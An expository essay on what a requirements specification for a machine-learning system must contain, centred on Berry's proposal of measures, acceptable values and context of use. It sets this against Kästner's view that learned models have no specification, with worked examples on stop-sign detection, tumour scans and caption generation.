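# What a requirements specification for a machine-learning system must contain to decide whether an implementation is correct

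## What it means to check a system against a specification, and what changes when nobody can write the rules

A requirements specification states what a system must satisfy before the people who ordered it accept it. Programmers build from it, and testers later compare the finished program with it. If the two agree, engineers call the program correct. This works when someone can write down which outputs are right for every input. Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of having people write the rules. People use it mostly for tasks where nobody can write down the right output for every input, such as recognising a stop sign in a photograph. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that finds out and writes down what a system is for. Its task here is to work out what a specification for such a program would have to contain.

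In that branch, a requirement describes what the stakeholders (customers, users and other people with an interest in the system) want to be true in the world once the system is in use. A specification describes what the system itself must do, and a tester can check an implementation against it.

### A date and a stop sign

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) uses a function called next_date as an example of ordinary software. The function takes a year, a month and a day and returns the date of the following day. Its specification fits in a few lines. The function must use the Gregorian calendar, return the result as a year, a month and a day, and report an error for any input that is not a valid date. Anyone who knows the calendar can work out from those lines what the function should return for any input, such as 14 June 2015 for 13 June 2015, or an error for 30 February 2010.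 A single wrong result proves that the function has a bug, but passing tests do not prove it correct, because a tester cannot try every date. Developers sometimes leave a known bug in place because fixing it would cost too much. As Kästner points out, they still call it a bug, and nobody is content with a next_date that gets 99 percent of dates right.

Berry observes in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, a technical report from the University of Waterloo, that the task of finding the images that contain a stop sign has "no actionable specification", meaning no description that a programmer or tester could apply to pick out all of those images and no others. The program receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Nobody has written down conditions on those numbers that hold for every photographed stop sign, including faded ones and ones half hidden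 by a branch, and fail for everything else.

When nobody can write the rules, testers also have difficulty knowing the expected output, which they call the oracle problem. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, compares testing a next-date function with testing a model that detects cancer in medical images. A computer can generate random inputs for both. The tester can then work out the expected dates or take them from an existing library. There is usually no such library for the medical images, so a person has to look at each one and record an answer.

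### Right on every input, or wrong seldom enough

A precise definition of correctness helps to locate what is missing. Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency*, a survey of computing methods that save energy or time by tolerating errors, define a specification as a relation: a set f\* of pairs (i, o), where o is an acceptable output for the input i. A computation f is correct if every pair that it produces lies in that set:

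for all i and o, if (i, o) ∈ f then (i, o) ∈ f\*.

Under this definition, an input may have several acceptable outputs, and quite different programs can satisfy the same specification. The specification need not be something a computer can run. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues also require a computation to give at least one output for every input. Otherwise, a program that never answered would satisfy every specification, because it would produce no input-output pair outside the set.

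The definition allows inexact answers. One of the survey's examples is a pedometer, whose wearer seldom cares about a small error in the step count. A specification could accept any count within, say, two steps of the true number. A count three steps off would then be an error, even if it occurred rarely.

When each input has exactly one acceptable output, the relation is a function. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies this to learned models, defining a model f as correct when f(x) = g(x) for every x in the input space, where g is the true function from inputs to required outputs. The paper adds that g is usually unknown. This definition makes as much sense for stop signs as for dates, if we accept that each image either contains a stop sign or does not. But a tester cannot check a stop-sign model against g, because nobody can write g down.

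Engineers therefore often fall back on an aggregate form of correctness. They choose a probability distribution P over inputs and a limit ε, and they ask that the system's error, averaged over inputs drawn from P, stay below the limit. If every unacceptable output counts as one error, the condition is

Pr [ (i, f(i)) ∉ f\* ] ≤ ε, for an input i drawn from P.

Stanley-Marbell and colleagues mention summarizing error by its average size or its worst case, as well as by its frequency. A limit on the worst case has the per-input form, since a single input whose error exceeds the limit violates it.

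A program can be incorrect by the per-input definition but correct by an aggregate one. Suppose a programmer writes next_date and forgets about leap years. The function is then wrong on two dates in every leap year: it gives 1 March as the day after 28 February, and it rejects 29 February as invalid. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, with 97 leap years, so the function is wrong on 194 of those dates, about 0.13 percent. It is therefore incorrect by the per-input definition, but it passes an aggregate limit of 1 percent if all dates are equally likely. If users asked only about February in leap years, the same code would be wrong on 2 of 29 dates, about 7 percent, and would fail that limit. An aggregate condition therefore has to state the distribution of inputs.

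The aggregate form is much more practical because the tester needs acceptable answers only for a sample of inputs, rather than a rule for all of them. However, the sample gives only an estimate. Nobody can calculate a model's exact error on unseen inputs, so learning theory bounds it instead. A model is called "probably approximately correct" when, with a chosen high probability over the draw of the training examples, its error rate is below a chosen limit.

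An error rate is also easy to misread. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* stresses that a fixed, deterministic model makes systematic errors, so if it gets an input wrong once, it will get that input wrong every time. A 5 percent error rate then means that the model always fails on certain inputs, which together make up 5 percent of the inputs it receives, not that each input has a one-in-twenty chance of going wrong. If the model misreads a stop sign, running it again on the same image will give the same wrong answer.

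### The wrong thing, built correctly

Checking an implementation against its specification is called verification. Validation is the separate matter of whether the specification, or the finished system, meets the customer's need. Kästner shows the difference with next_date. If the customer wanted dates in the Hebrew calendar, a flawless Gregorian function passes verification and fails validation. It is correct, and the customer has no use for it. (He holds that a learned model has no specification at all, which would leave only validation.)

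Failures of the second sort can cost lives. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes accidents caused by programming errors from those in which the software satisfies its specification but the results are still disastrous, because its engineers misjudged what people needed or how the surroundings behave. Carnegie Mellon University's *Gathering Requirements*, another set of lecture slides, cites a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council that attributed only 3 percent of fatal software accidents to bugs in code. Most of the failures it examined came from a poor understanding of the requirements or from usability problems.

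### What must hold outside the machine

The standard account of how a specification relates to a requirement comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in their 1997 paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. By Zave's own account, the two had felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic matters better. They divide the world into the machine, which the engineers build, and its environment, which is the part of the world that the machine affects and that affects it. The two meet at an interface of shared events and states, such as a signal from a sensor. In the notation that Berry uses, their formula is

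D, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, which states what we want to be true of the environment. S is the specification, which covers only what happens at the interface between the system and the environment. D is the set of domain assumptions, the statements about the environment that must be true for a system that meets S to also meet R. (Zave and Jackson use K for these, and Jackson, writing alone, uses E.) The sign ⊢ means entailment, so a person can deduce R from D and S without knowing anything else about the environment.

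Jackson works through the case of a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone has pressed a button. Software cannot move a lift car. It can set the direction of a motor, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. The domain assumptions supply the connection:

- With the motor on and set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below that floor to 0.25 inch above it.
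- When the motor goes off, the rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

A specification for an upward trip can then be short: set the motor upwards, switch it on, and switch it off when the sensor at the wanted floor comes on. The car runs on for 8 inches and halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets it run on for 12 inches, it halts 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip over the step, although the software has met its specification.

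The Carnegie Mellon slides on requirements describe the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing, and the requirement was that it should be available if and only if the plane is on the ground. The software could not observe this directly, so it inferred it from the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels, assuming that the wheels turn if and only if the plane has landed. The wheels did not turn on the wet runway, so the software, as specified, overrode the pilot's attempt to engage reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the runway.

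A reader can check on paper that R follows from D and S, but whether D is true and whether R holds once the machine is running are questions of fact. Berry therefore calls the truth of the whole formula empirical, despite its formal appearance. For conventional software, he treats only the claim that the code implements S as a matter of logic. For a learned system, he no longer treats even that claim as purely logical. He counts the training data as part of S, and because those data are about the world, the truth of S also becomes an empirical matter. D must then include the assumption that the data are true and representative.

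Researchers still apply the formula to machine learning. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. Such a system can satisfy R under the assumptions its builders had in mind but violate it under other conditions they would also have to accept as normal. The car failed to brake for some children, for some people crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather. Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog differently, as a sign that the builders had not defined the limits of D carefully enough.

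*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) summarizes Zave and Jackson's position: once D and S are in hand, the rest is largely the technical work of implementing S. The stop-sign task never reaches that stage by the usual route. Its requirement is easy to state in terms of streets and signs, but S must be stated in terms of what crosses the interface, here pixels in and answers out. Jackson had noticed the root of this problem long before deep learning. Engineers have designed keyboards so that there is never any doubt whether someone pressed a key. There is no such certainty in the rest of the physical world, where people may disagree about whether one car hit another. They may also disagree about whether a stop sign printed on a billboard is a stop sign, so somebody has to decide such cases one at a time.

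### Counting against a gold set

A gold set records such decisions as a set of inputs with answers that people have chosen and that everyone then treats as correct. The tester uses this small, finite part of the relation f\* in place of the rule, and calculates most of the usual measures by counting how often a system's answers agree with it.

In an invented example, doctors have examined 5,000 scans and found a tumour in 100 of them. A system goes through the same scans and returns those in which it detects a tumour.

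| | Tumour in the gold set | No tumour in the gold set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the system | 90 | 245 | 335 |
| Not returned | 10 | 4,655 | 4,665 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Prevalence is the share of candidates that are correct, here 100 of 5,000, or 2 percent. Recall is the share of correct candidates that the system returns, 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of returned candidates that are correct, 90 of 335, or about 27 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong candidates that the system returns, 245 of 4,900, or 5 percent.

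Berry explains recall and precision with the phrase "all and only", meaning that a perfect output contains all the correct answers and only correct answers. Recall measures how close the system comes to finding all the correct answers, and precision measures how close it comes to giving only correct ones. If both are 100 percent, the system agrees with the gold set on every input the set covers, and is correct in the per-input sense for those inputs.

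Counting right answers alone would hide most of this. The system above is right on 4,745 scans, or 94.9 percent, while a program that never returned anything would be right on 98 percent despite missing every tumour.

Precision and the false-alarm rate sound alike, and the table shows how far apart they can lie. The false-alarm rate is a share of the healthy scans, precision a share of the returned ones, and prevalence connects the two. With recall r, false-alarm rate a and prevalence p,

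precision = rp / (rp + a(1 − p)).

At a hospital where 20 percent of scans show a tumour, the system's precision would rise from 27 to 82 percent without any change to the system, provided its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

A tester can compute all of these numbers and still not know whether to accept the system. Missing ten tumours in a hundred, for example, might be an improvement on current practice or might be unacceptable. Berry asks how to write a requirements specification S for an artificial intelligence and its task so that checking whether the system satisfies S decides whether it does the task correctly. He thinks the literature has not answered this question satisfactorily, and he proposes that S include the measures, criteria for their acceptable values, and information about the context of use.

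## The proposal that measures, acceptable values and context together are the specification

Berry published his proposal in 2022 as a paper for a requirements engineering conference, and the technical report gives a longer version. The proposal grew out of conversations with people who build AI systems, which Berry (2021) recounts in *RE for AI*, a set of lecture slides. When he asked how they knew that a system was correct, they listed recall, precision, accuracy and other measures. He objected that those were evaluations, and asked which values would show that the system was correct. They shrugged, and he began to think that criteria for the values were missing.

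### People as the standard

A shorter set of slides, also called *RE for AI* (2021), credits the next step to Alessio Ferrari, who remarked to Berry during a workshop that an AI must mimic a human doing the same task. Berry reasons that without a complete description of the task, a system can only be compared with what people do, so he accepts what people do in practice, "while trying to avoid bias", as correct. A machine will rarely mimic people perfectly, so the specification has to describe the mimicry so that a tester can measure how close the machine comes.

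In this argument, people as a group supply the right answers, and individuals supply the standard of performance. If whatever a person did were correct by definition, nobody could make a mistake, and it would make no sense to say that people find 99 percent of stop signs. *Empirical Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements Engineering Tasks* (Berry, 2022) describes a way to build the set of right answers, called the gold set, that avoids this problem. Each expert first goes through the inputs alone. The experts then compare their answers and agree on a single gold set. Afterwards, the evaluator scores each expert's original answers against it.

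Humanly achievable recall and precision are the averages of the experts' individual recalls and precisions. Suppose three experts agree that 200 images contain a stop sign, after finding 197, 198 and 199 of them when working alone. The humanly achievable recall is then 99 percent. If all three experts make the same mistake, it goes into the gold set unnoticed.

### What the document has to contain

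Berry writes M₁ to Mₙ for the measures that people use to evaluate a system. A requirements specification needs these and also:

- a minimum or maximum value for each measure, which may be the value that people achieve;
- the relative importance of the measures, for cases in which improving one makes another worse;
- where people can vet the output (check it by hand to remove false alarms), the system's summarization, and the time a person needs to judge one item in the input and one in the output;
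- any data that the system needs in order to work correctly, such as training data.

Summarization has nothing to do with summarising text here. It is the share of the input that the system removes, so that people need not look at it:

summarization = 1 − (size of output / size of input).

Berry's proposal combines measures, acceptable values and information about the context of use. The context information appears throughout the rest of the list. Deciding how important recall is compared with precision requires knowing the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, and whether somebody will check the output. According to the shorter slides, context information is used to guide trade-offs between the measures and to decide borderline cases.

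A one-page diagram, *Time line of Validation of an AI, A, for task, T*, gives the order of the work. The engineers choose the measures. Experts then do the task on a representative input, which yields the correct answers and the human thresholds. The system is built only after this. The engineers run it on the same input and accept it if its measures are better than the experts'. Once it is in use, they watch for changes that the system causes in the world, since these may change the requirements.

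### A thousand images

Berry's running example has two systems with the same function. Each receives images and returns those that contain at least one stop sign. One, which we can call the collector, sorts a store of images to produce training data. The other, the detector, is trained on that data and runs in a self-driving car, where it signals the car to stop.

Suppose that the collector receives 1,000 images, of which 200 contain stop signs. It returns 400 images, and 190 of these really do contain one. Then

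recall = 190 / 200 = 95 percent,

precision = 190 / 400 = 47.5 percent,

summarization = 1 − 400 / 1,000 = 60 percent.

Of the 400 images returned, 210 are false alarms. Berry concludes that for the collector this poor precision "does not matter that much", because people have plenty of time to vet the output and only have to look through 400 images instead of 1,000. They look at about two images for every stop sign found, compared with five if they searched the whole store. He does worry that so many false alarms will discourage the vetters, and he suggests reminding them how much longer the full search would take.

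The same values would be unacceptable in the car. No one would have time to check the detector's answer before the car must brake, and a car that needed a person to check would not be driving itself. With a precision of 47.5 percent, more than half of the detector's signals to stop would be false, and the drivers behind might run into the car. With a recall of 95 percent, the detector would miss the sign in one of every twenty images that contain one. Berry therefore requires the detector to reach the human level on both measures without help.

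The two systems could share their code and training data, and they would then have the same recall and precision. Berry includes the context in the specification because only the context tells them apart. The context is needed to set the thresholds, which would be a minimum of 99 percent precision for the car and no minimum for the collector. If the thresholds covered every case that comes up, a tester could ignore the reasons for them. Berry keeps the context in the document for cases that they do not settle, such as a system that falls just short on one measure and does very well on the others.

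The context for vetting also varies. If a system looks for a tumour in one patient's radiograph, the examining doctor can take as long as necessary. If it searches the radiographs of many patients, the total vetting time matters, and this depends on how long each image takes to vet and how many images the system returns.

### The criterion applied to Berry's own figures

Berry accepts the collector if its recall after vetting exceeds the humanly achievable recall and vetting its output takes less time than doing the whole task by hand. In the example, the collector easily meets the second condition. The vetters see 400 images instead of 1,000, so they would save time even if each image took them twice as long.

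Vetting does not help the collector meet the condition on recall, because it can only remove images from the output. The ten images that the collector missed are among the 600 that nobody looks at. Berry guesses that people reach about 99 percent for both recall and precision on stop signs, but says somebody needs to test this.

| | Collector's raw output | After perfect vetting | People, by Berry's guess |
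|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% | about 99% |
| Precision | 47.5% | 100% | about 99% |

The collector therefore fails Berry's own criterion, though Berry does not draw this conclusion. He calls the values "not bad", particularly if the average person has a recall below 95 percent, but he guesses that people's recall is well above that. To beat 99 percent, the collector would have to find at least 199 of the 200 images.

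The longer slides put the human level at 99.99 percent, in which case only a perfect score would be enough. They also contradict themselves, since one slide says vetting can never increase recall and the next says it improves both recall and precision. The first is right, and in practice vetters lower recall a little because they reject some correct answers by mistake.

How much the failure matters depends on what happens to the ten missed images. The collector is supposed to produce correctly labeled images, some with a stop sign and some without. After perfect vetting, the 600 images that the collector did not return and the 210 that the vetters rejected would be labeled "no stop sign". Ten of these 810 labels would be wrong, and the detector would learn from them to ignore similar signs. If the engineers took their sign-free images from somewhere else, they would lose only ten useful examples.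 A document that described the context in enough detail would specify which case applies.

The human figure also depends on the context. A guess of 99 percent seems reasonable for a person who looks carefully at one image, but the alternative to the collector is a person who sorts thousands of images and gets bored. If such people found only 94 percent of the signs, the same collector would pass, provided its vetters made almost no mistakes. Whether it passes therefore depends on what share of the signs such people find, which nobody in the example has measured.

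Engineers who need higher recall can make the collector less strict, so that it returns more doubtful images. This normally lowers precision. At the extreme, the system returns every image, so its recall is 100 percent and its precision equals the prevalence, 20 percent here. Its summarization is zero, which means it filters out nothing.

Berry describes another remedy, from a start-up where his son was building systems for medical decisions. Several of the company's systems had precision close to the human level, but none had a recall above 50 percent. Since any two of them found mostly different correct answers, he recommended running them all and combining their results. If two systems each found half of the correct answers, and 5 percent of all correct answers were found by both, together they would find 95 percent, but the combined results would also include the false alarms from both.

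### Where the parts fall in the formula

Berry also fits his proposal into Zave and Jackson's formula D, S ⊢ R. For both systems, R is "Return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would." S consists of the measures and the criteria for their values. D consists of all the facts about the world needed to deduce R from S.

A programmer or tester cannot apply R directly, but they can check whether recall on a given gold set exceeds 99 percent. The criteria in S are linked to the phrase "as well as a human would" because they incorporate the human level of performance.

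The fit is inexact for two reasons. First, Berry's R describes what the system returns, whereas Zave and Jackson reserve R for what people want to be true of the environment, such as "the car stops at stop signs at least as reliably as a human driver". Second, D must then include many assumptions, including that the images in the gold set resemble those the car will meet on the road, that the experts' answers are right, and that the brakes work. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, describes the same gap for requirements such as fairness and robustness. Engineers cannot observe these directly, so they specify them through datasets and metrics, making assumptions that may be wrong.

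The other reason is that the context information has no single place in the formula. The fact that people have time to vet the collector's output describes the surroundings, so it belongs in D. Stakeholders also consider a missed sign worse than a false alarm, and this preference explains why S contains the thresholds it does. The requirements specification document therefore contains more than S. Berry treats the two as the same when he suggests in a footnote that the S of his original question could well be the S of the formula.

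### The origin in tedious searches

Berry took most of these ideas from his work on tools that help engineers search long documents. He calls a task "hairy" if people can do it easily on a small scale but find it unmanageable on a large one. One example is finding every ambiguous sentence in a long requirements document. Another is tracing, in which engineers look for the links between each requirement and the parts of the design or code that implement it.

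Berry gave an early form of his criterion in the abstract of a talk, *Requirements for Tools for Hairy Requirements or Software Engineering Tasks*. He argues that a recall of exactly 100 percent may be impossible, and that it is enough if a person with the tool achieves better recall than a person without it. In 2017 he added summarization, in *Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements and Software Engineering Tasks*. That paper cites Montgomery and Damian, who trained a model to predict which customer complaints would escalate. The model removed about 81 percent of the complaints from view and kept about 80 percent of those that mattered. A long journal article on evaluating such tools followed in 2021. Berry writes that its relevance to specifications for AI came as "a total surprise".

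His 2022 talk about that article begins with a tool that finds ambiguities with 85 percent recall and 40 percent precision. Berry argues that nobody can tell from these figures whether the tool is good. It is good if people doing the same search find 70 percent of the ambiguities, but bad if they find all of them. If the people vetting the tool's output wrongly discard a few correct answers, recall might fall to 83 percent. The tool is still worth using if people working without it find less than 83 percent and vetting takes less time than searching the original document. This holds only when somebody has to do the task anyway, for reasons such as safety or regulation. Otherwise, the alternative to the tool might be to do nothing.

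To make the comparison, evaluators have to record what each expert found alone and how long it took, and the same for each person who vets the tool's output. They seldom collect these data, and nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. The talk also gives an example of how figures for the tool alone may mislead. An engineer tries a new algorithm that has better recall but returns more false alarms. The vetters become less accurate as they work through the longer output, and recall after vetting drops below the human level. A specification that stated only the tool's recall would pass this worse arrangement.

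The 2017 paper also offers a way to put a number on the relative importance of recall and precision. The weight β is the time a person needs to find one correct answer by hand, divided by the time needed to reject one false alarm. With recall R and precision P, the two measures combine into one:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

When β is 1, precision and recall count equally, and many papers use this value by convention. One of Berry's estimates for tracing assumes that finding a link takes 15 minutes and rejecting a wrong one takes one minute, so β is 15. For the collector, a person has to look at five images to find one stop sign, so β is 5 if vetting an image takes as long as examining one in the store. The collector's combined score is 63 percent with β at 1 and 91 percent with β at 5. A threshold for this score would mean nothing unless the document also gave β and the reason for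 its value. Berry now thinks that squaring β favours recall too much. Without the squares, the collector's score with β at 5 would be 81 percent.

### How much precision one can give up

The proposal asks for the relative importance of the measures but gives no method for trading one against another. Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, supplies one for tasks in which people vet the output. He uses the tool's selectivity, the share of the input that it returns, which is 1 minus its summarization. We can count the correct answers in the output in two ways: as precision times the size of the output, or as recall times the number of correct answers in the input. Setting these equal and dividing by the size of the input gives

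selectivity = prevalence × recall / precision.

For the collector this is 0.2 × 0.95 / 0.475 = 0.4, which matches the 400 images out of 1,000. An engineer can also rearrange the formula to find the lowest precision that the people vetting the output can tolerate. They say how large an output they are willing to check, as a share of the input, and the lowest tolerable precision is prevalence × recall / that share. The table gives some of Berry's values for a tool with 100 percent recall.

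| Largest output that vetters accept, as a share of the input | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | impossible | 100% | 50% | 10% |

When correct answers are rare, a tool with very low precision can still save people most of the work, because searching by hand would mean checking even more wrong candidates for each correct one.

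Berry applies this to a choice between two tools for a task with a prevalence of 10 percent, in which people alone find 85 percent of the correct answers. One tool has 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision, and the other has 90 percent recall and 70 percent precision. When recall and precision are weighted equally, the second tool scores higher, at 79 percent compared with 67. On an input of 10,000 items, the first tool returns 2,000 items, including all 1,000 correct ones. The second returns about 1,290 and misses 100 correct ones. People vetting the first tool's output therefore check about 710 more items to find 100 more correct answers. That is about seven items for each additional correct answer, compared with ten for each correct answer in a search by hand. These figures support Berry's view that the extra vetting is well worth it if the task demands full recall.

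The formula also changed Berry's mind about a tracing tool. Merten and colleagues had tested tracing algorithms and dismissed one with 100 percent recall because its precision was only 2 percent. In the 2017 paper, Berry wrote that they should have been "ecstatic". In 2026 he put the figures into the formula. With a prevalence of 5.4 percent, his highest estimate for tracing tasks, the tool would have to return 2.7 times its input. This is impossible, since even a tool that returned everything would have a precision of 5.4 percent. With his lowest estimate, 0.7 percent, it would return 35 percent of its input, which he considers uncomfortably large. He now thinks the tool is probably not worth a second evaluation.

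The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any tool and any input. It does not determine how much vetting is tolerable; the vetters have to supply that figure. It also does not justify low precision in the self-driving car, where nobody does any vetting.

### Does such a specification decide anything?

Berry set out to find a specification that people could use to decide whether a system does its task correctly. He concludes that the decision will involve engineering judgement and will not be a simple yes or no. One could object that this leaves his question unanswered, because if engineers still have to judge the system after comparing it with its specification, the specification has not decided whether the system is correct.

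Berry says judgement is needed because the measures are vague. People are seldom certain which values of recall are good and which are bad, and even when they are certain of some, they cannot say where the boundary lies. He answers the objection by comparing such a specification to the criteria for requirements like "fast response time" or "friendly user interface", which he considers equally vague. Engineers have long worked with such requirements for ordinary software.

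The comparison shows that vagueness is no special defect of specifications for AI. It does not show that the vagueness has to remain. An engineer who wants to test "fast response time" replaces it with something like "the system answers 95 of every 100 requests within two seconds". Choosing two seconds takes judgement, but checking it does not. Engineers can do the same for recall. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) makes this the first step of its method for evaluating AI products. The engineers turn the business need into a criterion that is "objective, unambiguous, and measurable", with a lower limit for measures such as recall and an upper limit for measures such as the false-alarm rate. Uncertainty about where to put a limit does not prevent a definite result once somebody has chosen one. The collector shows this as well, because 95 percent is below 99 percent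 and no judgement is needed to see it. (Whether a measured value reflects the true one is a separate, statistical matter.)

Berry's case is stronger when several measures are involved. He asks what to do if one measure just misses its threshold while all the others beat theirs. He also imagines a task that is only fairly critical, a system that just misses its thresholds, and vetting that is somewhat slow. The system would fail under fixed thresholds in both cases, and the stakeholders might regret rejecting it, especially if the alternative is a long manual search that would find fewer correct answers. The people who set the thresholds cannot foresee every such combination. Leaving room for judgement can avoid some bad verdicts, but two competent evaluators may then disagree. Evaluators who already know the results may also find reasons to accept a system that they would have rejected beforehand.

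Context information is supposed to help here. The shorter slides give the example of a tool with better precision than humans and output that is fast to vet, but recall very slightly below the human level. They present this as a borderline case that depends on the context, but don't state whether the tool is acceptable. The facts listed are reasons for and against accepting the tool, and somebody still has to weigh them.

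Specification writers can do much of this weighing in advance. They might write that recall below the human level after vetting always means rejection, and that any precision is acceptable as long as the vetters need not look at more than 40 percent of the input. Under these rules, anyone who tested the collector would reject it and could say exactly why. So Berry's three parts can support a definite verdict if the stakeholders turn their preferences into rules before they see the results. Otherwise, the specification decides only the clear cases, in which a system meets all of its criteria or fails badly on an important one. Some engineers already write specifications that a computer can run. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes requirements made up of gold sets, scoring rules and threshold policies for systems built on large language models.

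Even a definite verdict would concern only aggregate correctness, since a detector that reached 99 percent recall would satisfy its specification and still miss some signs. Berry accepts this because accidents are also inevitable when people drive. He reasons that a detector at the human level on both measures would cause no more accidents than a person. That does not follow from the averages alone, since a detector could miss as many signs as people do but at more dangerous junctions. In the longer slides, he leaves the question of whether matching people is good enough to society, ethicists and liability law.

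### What Berry leaves open

Berry calls his list of parts a first attempt, based on one running example, and hopes that work on more systems will lead to a version that fits all of them. He is unsure which measures can be used. In medicine, for instance, correctly clearing a healthy patient may matter as much as finding a sick one, so specificity (the share of wrong candidates that the system correctly leaves out) may suit the task better than precision. Another possible measure is how often the system agrees with human judges. For tasks that recall and precision do not fit, the longer slides advise engineers to take whatever measures people already use for the task, apply them to both the system and human experts, and check that the system does at least as well as the experts.

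It is also unclear which human value should be the threshold. Andreas Vogelsang, a requirements engineering researcher, pointed out to Berry that in some contexts the minimum, maximum or median of the experts' results might be a better choice than the average. The choice can change whether a system passes. In the invented case of three experts who found 197, 198 and 199 of 200 signs, a system that found 198 would exceed the minimum, equal the average and fall short of the maximum.

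Berry has yet to work out what the specification should include about how well the training data represent the world, or how it should fit with industrial standards such as ISO 26262, which covers road vehicle safety. He also asks whether a system must mimic people at all. Mimicking people is the only overall requirement he considered, and he expects there may be others from which engineers could derive acceptable values.

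## Two rival views: the data are the specification, or there is none

Berry keeps the word "specification" but changes what the document contains. Christian Kästner, the software engineering researcher whose book supplied the next_date example, thinks learned models have no specification. Other engineers say the specification is the data, meaning the examples they use to train or test a model. If Kästner is right, Berry's document is not a specification. If the examples are enough on their own, the document needs no thresholds or account of the context.

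### Fit instead of correctness

Kästner asks what an output could be judged correct against, and compares the documentation of two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description refers to the relevant part of the US tax code. A programmer can implement the function from that description, and a colleague can use it without reading the source code. The other function returns the text spoken in a recording, and its description explains this purpose but not when a transcript is correct or good enough. Kästner thinks developers turn to machine learning precisely because they lack such criteria. They do have goals, intuitions and examples, and he allows that the examples "could be seen as partial or implicit specifications".

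Developers also treat failed tests differently. One wrong date shows a bug in next_date, but a developer would not reject a cancer-detection model because it misjudged one scan. According to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021), developers would be quite happy with 30 percent correct answers on some hard problems.

Kästner therefore recommends judging a model by its fit, meaning how well it serves a purpose despite some wrong outputs. He borrows the idea from the statistician George Box, who wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. Newton's laws are inaccurate at very high speeds and very small scales, but engineers rely on them because they know roughly where the laws fail. Kästner would like to know the same about learned models, for instance that a cancer model does not work on children.

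How accurate a model must be depends on its purpose. An accuracy of 99 percent may be exceptional for predicting cancer and terrible for preventing aircraft collisions. In drug discovery, 10 percent may be enough, because researchers are willing to look through many false leads. Accuracy must also be compared with a baseline. If a simple method already reaches 98.5 percent, a model with 99 percent removes only a third of the remaining errors.

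Kästner counts all of this as validation, since there is no specification to verify a model against. He advises developers not to talk about a "model bug" or a model's correctness, because people who hear these words expect every output to be right.

An obvious objection is that much ordinary software has no proper specification either. Kästner agrees that complete, formal ones are rare. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a set of slides from his course at Carnegie Mellon University, also says that software engineers seldom assure correctness and often settle for "good enough". Kästner and colleagues reply that engineers could still write a specification for ordinary software if they needed one. Programmers who disagree about a tax deduction can look up the tax code, and the answer will hold for every later case of the same kind, whereas people who disagree about a blurred photograph can only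 settle what to call that photograph. The reply works for the tax program, but it is weaker for software with a "friendly user interface", because nobody could write down the missing rules when asked.

### Learning as a kind of requirements engineering

Kästner also compares machine learning with the work of a requirements engineer, who interviews people with conflicting needs and writes a specification that suits most of them. A learning algorithm similarly finds rules that fit most of the data. Both generalize from particular observations, and neither has an earlier specification to check the result against. Training data that omit some kinds of patients are like interviews that omit some stakeholders.

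In this comparison, the trained model takes the place of the specification. It assigns a definite output to every input, and turning it into a running service is mostly routine. Engineers can check the service against the model in the ordinary way. For example, if they adapt a stop-sign model to a smaller chip, they can run both versions on the same images and treat any unintended difference as a bug.

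A model cannot be the standard for its own acceptance, though, because every model matches itself. A customer can read an ordinary specification and object to it before anyone writes code. Most learned models are too hard to interpret for that, as Kästner points out, so people have to judge them by their outputs. The course slides call the comparison a "pet theory" and warn that the analogy with verification and validation is likely to confuse people without a longer explanation.

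Berry cites an earlier essay by Kästner when he counts training data as part of the specification. The comparison in Kästner's book gives Berry little support, because the data there correspond to the interviews, which are evidence for a specification and not part of it.

### A blender on top of a cake

Engineers use specifications for more than the final decision to accept a system. They divide a large program into components, specify each one, and let separate teams build them. Kästner and colleagues show what happens to this method when the components are learned, using a case that Nushi and colleagues published in 2017. The system writes captions for photographs, and it consists of three models:

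- A detector looks for objects from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gives each one a confidence score.
- A language model turns the detected words into 500 plausible sentences without seeing the photograph.
- A ranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

A captioning system described one photograph as "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although it showed no blender. The detector had reported a blender, but with low confidence. The language model had produced an odd sentence from the words it received and ranked it only 108th out of 500. The ranker chose that sentence anyway, and none of the other leading candidates was much good. All three models contributed to the result, but no rules defined what each model had to do, so nobody can say which one was at fault. A team that could afford to improve only one model would not know which to choose.

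Repairing a component can even make the caption worse. Another photograph showed a teddy bear and a keyboard, and the system described a teddy bear sitting on a computer. The researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the word "computer" and raising the confidence for everything in the picture to the maximum. The new caption included a person wearing glasses, who was not in the picture. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the higher score for "glasses" made captions mentioning glasses more likely to be chosen, and that the language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear in glasses.

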